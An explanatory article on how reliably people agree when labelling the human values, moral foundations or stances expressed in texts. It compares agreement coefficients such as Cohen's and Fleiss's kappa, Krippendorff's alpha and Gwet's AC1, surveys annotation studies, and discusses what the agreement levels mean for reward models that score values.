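# How reliably people agree on the values a text expresses, and what that means for reward models

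## What does it mean to label the values in a text, and how is agreement counted?

Value annotation means reading a text and recording which human values it expresses. Suppose a town newsletter says, "From September, cars may not use the streets beside our schools." One reader finds safety in the sentence, because the ban keeps traffic away from children. A second finds care for the environment, because fewer cars mean cleaner air. A third finds freedom, because the ban takes some of it away from drivers. The sentence gives no reason for the ban, so each reader had to infer a value, and nothing in the wording shows that any of them is wrong.

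Psychologists and political scientists collect thousands of labels like these to study how people argue, and computer scientists use them to train programs that detect values automatically. AI developers also use such judgements to build a model that can score another model's answers while that other model is being trained. The scoring model must give a score even where readers disagreed, so it matters how much they agree. The level of agreement depends on what the readers were labelling and how the researcher counts a match.

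### What a label is about

A text is only evidence of the values its author holds. Value expression is the extent to which readers see a text as conveying a given value, whether or not its author holds that value. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* with the message "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." This is probably a complaint about women's rights, and so about fairness, if a secular liberal wrote it, but more likely a complaint about purity if a conservative Christian did. Annotators, the people who assign labels to texts, often see only the words. Hoover and colleagues trained theirs to go by explicit signals and to infer the author's intention only where the inference was strongly defensible. They also warned against reading too literally. For example, a person who threatens to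 murder a dog for being too cute is not writing about harm.

Stance is the position a text takes toward a named target, usually for, against or neither. Texts with opposite stances can express the same value. For example, a supporter of the school-street ban may appeal to the safety of children, while an opponent may appeal to the safety of patients whose ambulance can no longer take the shortest route.

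In a compliance judgement, an annotator decides whether an answer conforms to a value or principle stated in advance. A chatbot's reply about bus times can comply with a principle of honesty without expressing any value, provided the times are right, while a reply that praises honesty and then invents the times does not comply. Annotators may therefore agree closely on which values a text expresses and still disagree on whether it complies with a given principle.

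### Three labelling schemes

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described basic human values as broad goals that guide people across situations. His 1992 scheme has ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them in a circle where neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict, as power and achievement do with universalism and benevolence. In 2012 he and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) used these 19 to label news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, with a second label for whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. Under this scheme, the first reader of the newsletter would write "security: societal, attained" and the third would write "self-direction: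 action, constrained".

Neighbouring values are hard to separate because their definitions often depend on motive. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition in automatic value detection on the same data, defines each of the 19 values. Protecting people counts as "security: societal" if the point is to avert a danger or preserve stability, and as "universalism: concern" if the point is empathy or justice, especially for the vulnerable. Scharfbillig and colleagues quote a real sentence that one expert labelled "universalism: concern" and the other "security: societal". It argued that if states concentrated on the driving tests critical to safety, more qualified drivers would be available to get children to school. The expert who chose security had highlighted the opening clause about safety-critical testing, while the other had left it out.

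Moral foundations theory covers only moral concerns, while Schwartz's scheme also includes goals such as pleasure and success. It has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Hoover and colleagues had annotators label virtues and vices separately, because a message about someone getting hurt need not express care. A label for texts with no moral content brings the total to 11, and a text can have several labels. In their coding guide, the sample line "Cause I want to be anarchy, Its the only way to be" is labeled subversion. The newsletter sentence is harder to label, because one annotator might mark care and another might reasonably call it nonmoral.

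A stance label only has meaning in relation to a target. For the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern", the tweet "Global warming is a HOAX!" is labelled "against". Zhang (2026), in *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, gives a harder example: "Climate change is real, but carbon tax will destroy the economy." Zhang imagines three annotators. One chooses "favor" because the writer accepts the science, and two choose "against" because the writer rejects the main policy response. The majority label (the one that most annotators chose) is "against", and the other annotator's choice is treated as a mistake. Yet all three understood the text. According to Zhang, they made the same judgements about its parts but weighted those parts differently when they had to choose one label.

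### From labels to a training score

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can often rate arithmetic or computer code by checking the result or running tests. No such program can check whether an answer respects a person's autonomy, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human or machine judgements and use its output as the score. For values, a verifier is a learned model that scores whether an output complies with a stated value, and it acts as a reward model whenever training uses its score. Developers can also use a verifier without training on its score, to filter finished answers or to test a model before release. They usually use reinforcement learning late, after the policy has learned to predict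 text and imitate example answers. The policy may then write far more answers than any group of people could read, so the verifier scores them in place of the few people who supplied its labels. If those people shared a habit in how they read texts, the verifier can learn that habit along with the value.

### Five ways to count a match

Suppose two annotators go through $n$ texts and decide, for each, whether one particular value is present. Both mark it in $a$ texts, only the first annotator marks it in $b$, only the second in $c$, and neither in $d$. Raw agreement is the share of texts on which their decisions match:

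$$A_o = \frac{a+d}{n}$$

Some of those matches would happen by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio describe dialogues in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the utterances. A long list of values can also raise raw agreement. If the first two newsletter readers treat Schwartz's 19 values as yes-or-no boxes and each tick a different one, they disagree completely about what the sentence expresses but still match on 17 of the 19 boxes, a raw agreement of 0.89. With the ten-value list, they would score 0.80.

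Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what random labelling would give. Most of the coefficients share one formula:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so the numerator is the agreement found beyond chance and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement equal to $A_e$. Statisticians disagree about what $A_e$ should be. The first annotator marks a share $p_1=(a+b)/n$ of the texts, the second marks a share $p_2=(a+c)/n$, and $p$ is the average of the two shares.

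**Cohen's kappa** keeps each annotator's own rate of marking: $A_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

**Fleiss's kappa** pools the annotators' rates of applying a label into a single rate, $p$, and calculates the agreement expected by chance as $A_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. With two annotators, it is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. With more than two, the researcher averages agreement over all pairs of annotators. Artstein and Poesio trace much confusion to the name, because many papers that report "kappa" mean Fleiss's version and many others mean Cohen's.

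**Krippendorff's alpha** is calculated from disagreement as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, with $D_o=(b+c)/n$ and $D_e = 2p(1-p)\cdot\frac{2n}{2n-1}$. The last factor is a small-sample correction, and without it alpha would equal Fleiss's kappa. Alpha pools the annotators' rates, and in large samples it approaches Scott's pi, according to *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) mistakenly equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa.

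Alpha also handles missing labels and allows partial credit for near misses. Partial credit can change the result a great deal. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the points into account and 0.48 when it treated every mismatch the same. A researcher could likewise get a higher alpha from the same labels by giving partial credit for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle.

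**Prevalence-adjusted kappa** (PABAK, short for "prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa") fixes $A_e$ at 0.5 whatever the annotators do, which reduces the formula to $2A_o - 1$. For a yes-or-no label, it equals S, a coefficient from 1954.

For a yes-or-no label, **Gwet's AC1** calculates chance agreement as $A_e = 2p(1-p)$. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the general formula for $k$ labels with shares $p_j$ as $A_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that, for a yes-or-no label, Gwet's chance agreement is exactly one minus the chance agreement in Fleiss's kappa. As a value becomes rarer, chance agreement therefore rises toward 1 in Fleiss's formula and falls toward 0 in Gwet's.

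### A rare value, worked through

Suppose two annotators label 100 texts for a value that rarely appears. Both mark it in 4 texts, only the first marks it in 6, only the second marks it in 6, and neither marks it in 84. Each annotator has marked 10 texts, so the proportions they marked are $p_1=p_2=p=0.10$.

Raw agreement is $(4+84)/100 = 0.88$. Chance agreement for either kappa is $0.01+0.81=0.82$, so kappa is $(0.88-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.33$. Alpha, with its small correction, is 0.34. PABAK is $2\times0.88-1=0.76$. For AC1, chance agreement is $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$, so AC1 is $(0.88-0.18)/(1-0.18)=0.85$.

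These figures describe the same hundred texts. At least one annotator saw the value in 16 of them, and both saw it in only 4.

The table compares this case with three others. In "random marks", each annotator still marks one text in ten, but at random, and the cells show the average outcome. In "one never marks", the second annotator leaves every box empty. In "common value", there are again 12 disagreements, but each annotator marks half the texts.

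| | Rare value | Random marks | One never marks | Common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both / first only / second only / neither | 4 / 6 / 6 / 84 | 1 / 9 / 9 / 81 | 0 / 10 / 0 / 90 | 44 / 6 / 6 / 44 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.005 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| PABAK | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
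| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Both marked, of texts either marked | 4 of 16 | 1 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 44 of 56 |

The coefficients coincide when the value is common, so their spread in the rare case comes entirely from how often the label occurs (its prevalence). Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) pointed out this effect in *The Kappa Statistic*, and many researchers now call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox. Zhang chose AC1 to avoid it. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage when there are few marks.

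Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, even annotators who paid no attention would agree most of the time, so the test is whether annotators agree on the rare one. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare label, kappa is close to the share of texts marked by one annotator that the other also marked. Here that share is 4 out of 10, or 0.4, and the exact formula gives 0.33.

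Annotators who marked the texts at random, without reading them, would average an AC1 of about 0.78, so the 0.85 of the annotators who did read them is only slightly better. Hayes and Krippendorff had already rejected S, another name for PABAK, partly because rarely used categories inflate it. They held that a score of zero should mean that the labels are unrelated to the texts. AC1 also fails this requirement when a label is rare. Menzner and Leidner accept this as a property of the two formulas and advise against treating either as the one correct measure of reliability.

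If one annotator never marks the value, raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 all go up, even though the two annotators no longer have any positive cases in common. Something similar happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms as people describe them on social media. Two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct. Cohen's kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave the same verdict every time. The paper attributes the zeros to prevalence and treats the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The pipeline may well have been right nearly every time, but an annotator who always gives the same verdict provides no evidence that they can tell good outputs from bad ones, and a high AC1 does not supply that evidence.

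Cohen's kappa can rise when annotators differ systematically. If all 12 disagreements about the rare value went the same way, the first annotator would mark 16 texts and the second only the 4 they share, so the first would plainly have a lower threshold. Fleiss's kappa and alpha would hardly change, but Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.33 to 0.36, because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate, and that figure falls as the two rates diverge in this example. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a flaw, since stable differences between annotators are themselves a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio agree that pooled coefficients are better when a researcher wants to know whether other annotators would produce the same labels. They add that the numerical difference is usually small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

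Neither kappa nor alpha is sufficient alone. A kappa of 0.33 does not show that both annotators judged the value absent in 84 texts, and agreement on absence sometimes matters. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, where nearly every box should stay empty and the airline learns something useful when two engineers leave the same box empty. For someone who wants a verifier to recognise a rare value, though, the 16 texts that at least one annotator marked carry most of the information, and the annotators disagree on 12 of them. An AC1 of 0.85 quoted alone would not show that disagreement.

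A corpus-wide agreement figure averages over many values at once, and Menzner and Leidner show that this average weights them unequally. With Fleiss-type chance correction, each value counts in proportion to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of texts in which it is present, so a value present in half the texts counts about thirteen times as much as one present in 2% of them. With AC1, the rarer value counts nearly twice as much as the common one. Two research teams that each report one overall coefficient could therefore be summarising agreement on largely different values.

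Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval. For the rare value, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.62 for Cohen's kappa, which covers both near-random labelling and fairly good agreement.

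### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Researchers usually take an alpha of 0.8 as the mark of good reliability and don't draw even tentative conclusions below 0.667, a threshold Scharfbillig and colleagues call "commonly cited". Artstein and Poesio trace both figures to Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. Krippendorff offered the lower figure very cautiously. Jean Carletta repeated both in 1996, in the article that made chance-corrected agreement standard in computational linguistics, and researchers in that field have aimed for them ever since. By 2004, Krippendorff treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard".

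The formula for alpha does not determine either number, and other fields draw the lines elsewhere. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 to call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", and many medical researchers accept anything above 0.4. In a 2002 textbook that Artstein and Poesio quote, Neuendorf writes that everyone would accept 0.90 and that 0.80 would do in most situations. According to James, Wong and colleagues argue that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, and that researchers should compare agreement with what a repeat of the same annotation achieves.

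Hayes and Krippendorff base the threshold for alpha on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be in a particular study. In their newspaper example, the 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The same ratings would be safe to use in a study that required 0.70 but very probably not reliable enough for one that required 0.80.

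A threshold set for one coefficient also doesn't apply to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* looked at clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders and found that one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale this way because the two coefficients are not comparable. The gap is larger for the rare value, which has an AC1 of 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold, but an alpha of 0.34, about half the 0.667 threshold.

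In a separate chapter on agreement, Artstein argues that researchers should use these studies to explore patterns in the data, not merely to accept or reject a labelling scheme. This advice suits value labels well because researchers can't tell from an alpha of 0.5 alone whether the annotators were careless or were careful but read many sentences like the one in the newsletter.

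## How far do people agree on the basic human values in a text?

Reported agreement on Schwartz's basic human values ranges from almost zero to about 0.8 on chance-corrected coefficients. For the ValuesML collection, Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to label 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages. Their agreement was near the middle of that range, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.546 for the ten broad values and 0.486 for the 19 narrower ones. Both figures are below the customary threshold of 0.667.

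Reported agreement varies widely, partly because researchers gave annotators different tasks. Some only had to name the value in a passage, while others also had to decide whether it expressed one, and people disagree about that too.

### Naming a value that both readers have noticed

Before annotation began, the ValuesML experts studied a shared guide, practised on flashcards at four levels of difficulty, and all labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They then highlighted passages, usually up to a sentence long, and attached a value to each. If several values seemed possible, the guide's rule was to prefer the one that the passage expressed most directly. The leaders of the language teams met every week for about a year to settle hard cases. Alpha stayed fairly stable within each team over that time, so the meetings did not visibly improve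 agreement, though they may have kept it from falling.

Agreement differed a great deal between teams. For the ten broad values, alpha was 0.696 in Greek and 0.685 in French, but only 0.409 in English and 0.367 in German, with the other five languages in between. With 19 values, only the Greek team passed 0.667. The English and German teams were the largest, with ten annotators each, while the Greek team had five and the French team six. Small teams may develop common habits more easily, but the Dutch team had only four annotators and reached just 0.411. Each team also read different texts, so it is unclear from these figures whether the Greek annotators interpreted texts more similarly or had easier ones.

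All of these figures leave out disagreement about which passages to highlight. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated alpha only on passages that both experts had highlighted, with at least half of the words in common. If only one expert highlighted a sentence, there was no second label to compare, so they excluded the sentence.

Suppose two experts each highlight ten passages in an article, five of the passages overlap, and the experts give the same value to four of those five. They agree on 80% of the passages they both highlighted. But they highlighted 15 different passages in total, and they agree on both the presence and the name of a value in only four of them, or 27%. The ValuesML alphas correspond to the 80%, after a correction for chance.

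The half-overlap rule was a reasonable choice for the question it was used to answer. Compared with requiring identical passages, it roughly doubled the number of comparable pairs and changed the coefficient by only about 0.02. The experts evidently often picked out the same thought but chose different start and end points for the passage. Curators later ruled on the disputed passages, including the ones that did not overlap, so the published labels are more consistent than the experts' original annotations. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that the curators may have introduced their own bias.

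In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two of twelve annotators read each short Russian text and had to choose exactly one of the ten values. They could not answer "none", so they did not have to judge whether a text expressed any value at all. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the 1,000 texts, which gives a kappa of 0.582.

These texts were probably easier to label than most. Nobody wrote them to express a particular value, but the researchers selected them because two language models agreed on which value each one expressed. Both models labeled 43,165 texts from a pool of 70,649, and the researchers kept the 14,516 (about a third) on which the models chose the same value. They then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. People still disagreed on more than a third of the texts selected this way.

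The even split between values also raises kappa. With ten equally common values, chance agreement is about 0.10, so 62.4% agreement gives a kappa of (0.624 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.582. The same agreement would give a lower kappa in ordinary text, where a few values dominate.

In 339 of the 376 texts on which the two people disagreed, one of them chose the same value as the models. Chetvergov and colleagues take the disagreements as a sign that many texts have a plausible second reading. Because each person had to choose a single value, we can't tell whether the two saw different values or saw the same two and ranked them differently.

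### Deciding whether a value is there at all

Deciding whether a value is present can depend on a fine distinction. Under Touché's definition, a sentence expresses "power: resources" only if money is an essential part of the reasoning, as when a writer objects to a plan because its costs are "out of control". Merely mentioning budgets, costs or growth is not enough. Two careful readers can easily differ over whether a passing complaint about costs qualifies.

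Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, asked people whether posts on the Russian social network VKontakte expressed any value at all. Fleiss's kappa was 0.44 among crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) and 0.53 among three experts. The crowdworkers tended to miss values that the experts found in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life. The experts agreed about as well on whether a post expressed a value as the ValuesML experts did on which value a text expressed. The two numbers can't simply be combined, because the texts and coefficients differ, but readers who must make both decisions can disagree on either one.

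Milkova and Rudnev then asked about particular values in two ways. Three experts took one value at a time and answered yes or no for 200 posts per value. Their kappa averaged 0.301 over the ten values, from 0.093 for conformity to 0.534 for hedonism. Three other experts read a separate set of 1,000 posts and could give each post several values. Their overall kappa was 0.60, with conformity again lowest at 0.27 and benevolence highest at 0.75. The plain average of their ten kappas, which compares more fairly with 0.301, is 0.49.

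Crowdworkers have labelled arguments in a similar way, with a much longer list of values. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) used 54, such as "have privacy" and "be humble", made by subdividing Schwartz's values and adding some from other surveys. Each argument consisted of a conclusion and a reason for or against it. Annotators imagined asking the speaker "Why is that good?" and decided, for each value, whether it might be part of the answer. Three people judged each of 5,270 arguments, and alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. Kiesel and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to the difficulty of keeping 54 values in mind, and noticed that annotators sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them.

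Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, repeated the procedure on 4,780 new arguments with 13 of the 27 original annotators and got an alpha of 0.41. Nearly all the earlier arguments had come from a single American source, while the new ones included political proposals from across Europe, a collection of Islamic religious texts and editorials from *The New York Times*. Less familiar material is a likely reason for the drop. The loss of about half the annotators could also have contributed, as could the difference in calculation, since the 2022 figure is an average over values and the later one is an overall alpha.

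The same list of 54 values produced almost no agreement in a small Dutch study. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators 50 short answers from residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, explaining their preferences for local energy policy. After the researchers merged the 54 values into 20 groups, Fleiss's kappa was 0.014. The same five people reached 0.514 on the topic of each answer, so they were not labelling at random. Part of the low score may come from how kappa treats answers with several values. If each combination of values counts as its own category, two people who share one value out of two count as disagreeing completely.

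Annotators can also differ in how readily they see any value. *Agree to Disagree*, by Pretnar Žagar, describes a trial at the universities of Helsinki and Ljubljana in which colleagues labelled what members of parliament had said about AI. They could choose up to three of 67 values, or answer that there was none or that they needed more context. Of the 140 speeches, only the 20 Finnish and 20 Slovenian ones had more than one annotator. Agreement was poor on every measure except one, a kappa slightly above 0.2 for the Finnish speeches. One annotator named no value in seven of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven.

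The annotators also had no rule about whose values to record. In one of the British speeches, the MP Kemi Badenoch said that many colleagues enjoyed driving and saw driverless cars as a threat, while she hated driving and would rather have the time. An annotator could record independence as the colleagues' value, convenience as Badenoch's, or both. Pretnar Žagar points out that both sides could even claim independence, the colleagues from the machine and Badenoch because of it.

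### Rating every value in a post

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) had the most annotators of these studies. The researchers collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They used GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable, and to roughly rate the values in the rest so that they could include enough posts with rarer values. Then 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. A typical post had six raters.

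Participants first practised on four posts and then had to pass a short test. They rated each of the 19 values from 0 to 6. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and opened the narrower values in a group only if they saw the broad value in the post. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters saw concern for equality in it, and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw because they read the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can know of other people.

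Each participant rated a post with a list of 19 numbers. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of two such lists, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. The average correlation between two people who had rated the same post was 0.201. The correlation between one person's ratings and the rounded average of everyone else's was 0.260. This second figure tended to rise as the average included more people, so people as a group share some view of a post, even if any two of them may not.

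Epstein and colleagues call their measure extremely conservative and treat 0.201 as a lower bound on agreement. Most ratings are zero, so a small change in one rating can move that value past many others in the ranking. Suppose one reader of the newsletter sentence about the school-street ban gives a 1 only to security, another gives a 1 only to care for nature, and both give 0 to everything else. They match on 17 of the 19 values, but their rank correlation is −1/18, slightly worse than no relation. If both readers give every value a zero, their perfect agreement is left out of the average because the correlation is undefined.

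It may not be a true lower bound, however. The correlation is also undefined when only one of the two raters gives all zeros, which is a disagreement over whether the post expresses any value. Dropping these pairs makes agreement look better. Rank correlation ignores how strongly people rate, too. If one person gives security a 1, another gives it a 6, and both give everything else a zero, their ratings correlate perfectly. Epstein and colleagues advise using the figures for comparison, not as absolute levels.

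They also measured distance on the 0-to-6 scale, which is easier to interpret. The average rater was 1.11 points away from the average of the others. Caring and humility had the largest gaps, at 1.62 each, and personal security had the smallest, at 0.41. But if raters seldom see a value in the texts, most of them give it a zero and the gap is small, so the 0.41 doesn't necessarily mean that people agree on when a text expresses personal security.

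To find out why ratings differed, Epstein and colleagues tested whether people's own values predicted their ratings, controlling for characteristics such as age and party. They found a link for 8 of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. The researchers suggest that people may project what they care about onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely than others to see six of the values, including hedonism, humility and nature.

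Projection does not appear to be the main source of disagreement, because it doesn't show up most clearly where raters were furthest apart. The eight values include the three with the smallest gaps (personal security, dominance and resources) but none of the three most disputed (caring, humility and dependability). Much of the disagreement over caring and humility must have another cause, perhaps that people understand those words differently.

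### Comparing models' labels with people's

Epstein and colleagues compared three models with people on 1,496 posts kept out of training. GPT-4o without extra training had an average correlation of 0.165 with individual raters, lower than the 0.201 between two people. The researchers then trained it further on average ratings for 600 posts, chosen because raters had agreed unusually well on them. Its correlation rose to 0.294, about the same as that of the average rating from eight or more people.

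The last model adjusted these predictions to each person. In a preliminary study, 51 people had rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers found 25 patterns that accounted for 86% of the variation between people's ratings. The researchers turned each pattern into a question about a particular value in a particular post, and participants in the main study answered all 25. With those answers, the personalised model reached 0.334. The gain of 0.04 is modest, but random slips would not have produced it, because a person's answers about one set of posts helped to predict their ratings of others.

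Milkova and Rudnev had GPT-4 label 20,000 VKontakte posts, judging each post five times for every value. They then checked a sample against the labels from the experts who had taken one value at a time. When they counted a value as present if at least three of the five runs had marked it, GPT-4 caught 89% of the values that most experts had marked, on average, but the experts supported only 44% of GPT-4's positive labels. Requiring four of the five runs lowered the first figure to 80% and raised the second to 53%.

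The model's five runs agreed with one another far more than the experts did, with a mean kappa of 0.649 against 0.301. This is a weak kind of reliability, because five runs of one model resemble one person labelling the same post five times, and that person can make the same mistake each time.

GPT-4 leaned toward openness to change. Milkova and Rudnev found this in the 1,000 posts where experts could choose several values, after sorting the values into Schwartz's four broad domains. Among posts that most experts had placed under conservation (security, conformity and tradition), GPT-4 put about 10% under openness to change instead. It did the same with about 10% of the posts that the experts had placed under self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). This happened repeatedly with posts about wanting to be healthy, which the experts read as a wish for security and GPT-4 apparently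 classified as self-improvement.

Milkova and Rudnev trained a smaller model on these labels. On new posts, it reached an F1 score of 0.71, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. GPT-4 had labelled the new posts as well, so the score mostly measures how well the smaller model copied GPT-4. Compared with human experts, the smaller model, like GPT-4, assigned the value "openness to change" too often.

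### The studies side by side

The last column shows whether the score reflects cases in which one reader saw a value and the other saw none.

| Study | Annotators | Texts | Choice | Agreement | Disagreement over presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 66 trained experts, mostly two per text | 2,648 articles and manifesto excerpts, nine languages | A value for each highlighted passage | Alpha 0.546 (10 values), 0.486 (19 values) | Left out |
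| Chetvergov and colleagues | 12 people with a guide, two per text | 1,000 short Russian texts | Exactly one of 10 values | Kappa 0.582 | Left out |
| Milkova and Rudnev | Crowdworkers; three experts | VKontakte posts | Any value, yes or no | Fleiss's kappa 0.44; 0.53 | Counted |
| Milkova and Rudnev | Three experts | 200 posts per value | One given value, yes or no | Mean Fleiss's kappa 0.301 | Counted |
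| Milkova and Rudnev | Three other experts | 1,000 posts | Any number of 10 values | Fleiss's kappa 0.60 overall, mean 0.49 | Counted |
| Kiesel and colleagues | Crowdworkers, three per argument | 5,270 arguments | Yes or no for 54 values | Mean alpha 0.49 | Counted |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | 13 crowdworkers, three per argument | 4,780 arguments | Yes or no for 54 values | Alpha 0.41 | Counted |
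| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | Five people | 50 survey answers | 54 values, merged into 20 | Fleiss's kappa 0.014 | Counted |
| Pretnar Žagar | Project colleagues | 40 parliamentary speeches | Up to three of 67 values | Poor; one kappa above 0.2 | Counted |
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,079 members of the public | 5,211 posts on X | 0 to 6 for 19 values | Rank correlation 0.201 | Partly counted |

### Why the figures differ

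A long list of values lowers agreement by adding near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy, and by giving annotators more to remember. It also makes agreement by chance less likely. Pretnar Žagar calculates that 67 values allow 50,184 different answers, so two people choosing at random would give the same one about 0.002% of the time, but a chance-corrected coefficient already accounts for this.

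Merging similar values shows that choosing between them accounts for a fairly small part of the disagreement. Going from 19 values to ten raised the ValuesML alpha by 0.06 overall and by 0.001 in Italian. So most of the experts' disagreements were between different broad values, like the sentence about driving tests that one expert labelled security and the other universalism. When Milkova and Rudnev merged their ten values into four domains, the average kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.56, but the overall figure rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. The length of the list also can't explain why Kiesel and colleagues got 0.49 and Dobrinoiu and colleagues got 0.01, since both used the same 54 values.

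Training seems to help a little. Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Milkova and colleagues, report that alpha is only 0.10 to 0.11 higher among experts than among non-experts. That estimate appears to come from the VKontakte project, where the kappas for spotting any value, 0.53 and 0.44, show a similar gap. It therefore concerns whether people notice values, and may not hold for telling security from universalism. Scharfbillig and colleagues preferred experts mainly because their judgements stay closer to Schwartz's theory.

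The choice of texts probably matters more. By one estimate, only about a third of everyday texts express any values. Scharfbillig and colleagues therefore had the team leaders pick articles that seemed to express values, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts that two models had interpreted the same way. At the top of the range, two annotators in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.81 on 240 model-written texts. A verifier that scores a chatbot's answers would also be reading model-written text, so agreement on ordinary posts may understate how well people would agree on those answers, while agreement on texts picked for their clarity overstates it.

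Agreement also depends on how much of the writer's reasoning the annotator can see. Crowdworkers judging 54 values in arguments agreed better than experts judging one value at a time in VKontakte posts. An argument comes with a conclusion and a stance on it, so the reader knows what the reason is supposed to support, while a post may be a single line about being tired of the truth. Kiesel and colleagues also asked only whether a value *might* be the speaker's justification, and two readers can both say yes without agreeing on the speaker's main motive.

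The form of the question may also affect agreement. Milkova and Rudnev suspect that an expert who is asked only about conformity may say no because the post fits tradition better, even though the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Experts who could give several values did agree more, but they were different people reading different posts. Forced choice turns two overlapping readings into complete disagreement. It also prevents anyone from answering that a text expresses no value, which hides disagreement about whether one is present.

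None of these researchers gave the same texts to the same people under two designs, so how much each cause contributes remains a matter of judgement. The effect of how a study treats the absence of a label would be the easiest to check, because Scharfbillig and colleagues could recalculate alpha from their existing labels, this time counting every sentence that only one expert highlighted.

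## How far do people agree on the moral foundations in a text?

Judging by published coefficients, people agree less on the moral foundations in a text than on its basic human values. Much later research relies on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (2020). Across six of its seven subjects, half of the Fleiss's kappas for individual virtues and vices are 0.23 or lower, and none reaches the customary threshold of 0.667. Part of the gap comes from how the coefficients were calculated. The ValuesML experts' alphas exclude passages where only one expert saw a value. The Twitter annotators had to decide whether each label applied to every tweet, so their kappas include such disagreements, which lower the score.

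### Thirteen students and 35,108 tweets

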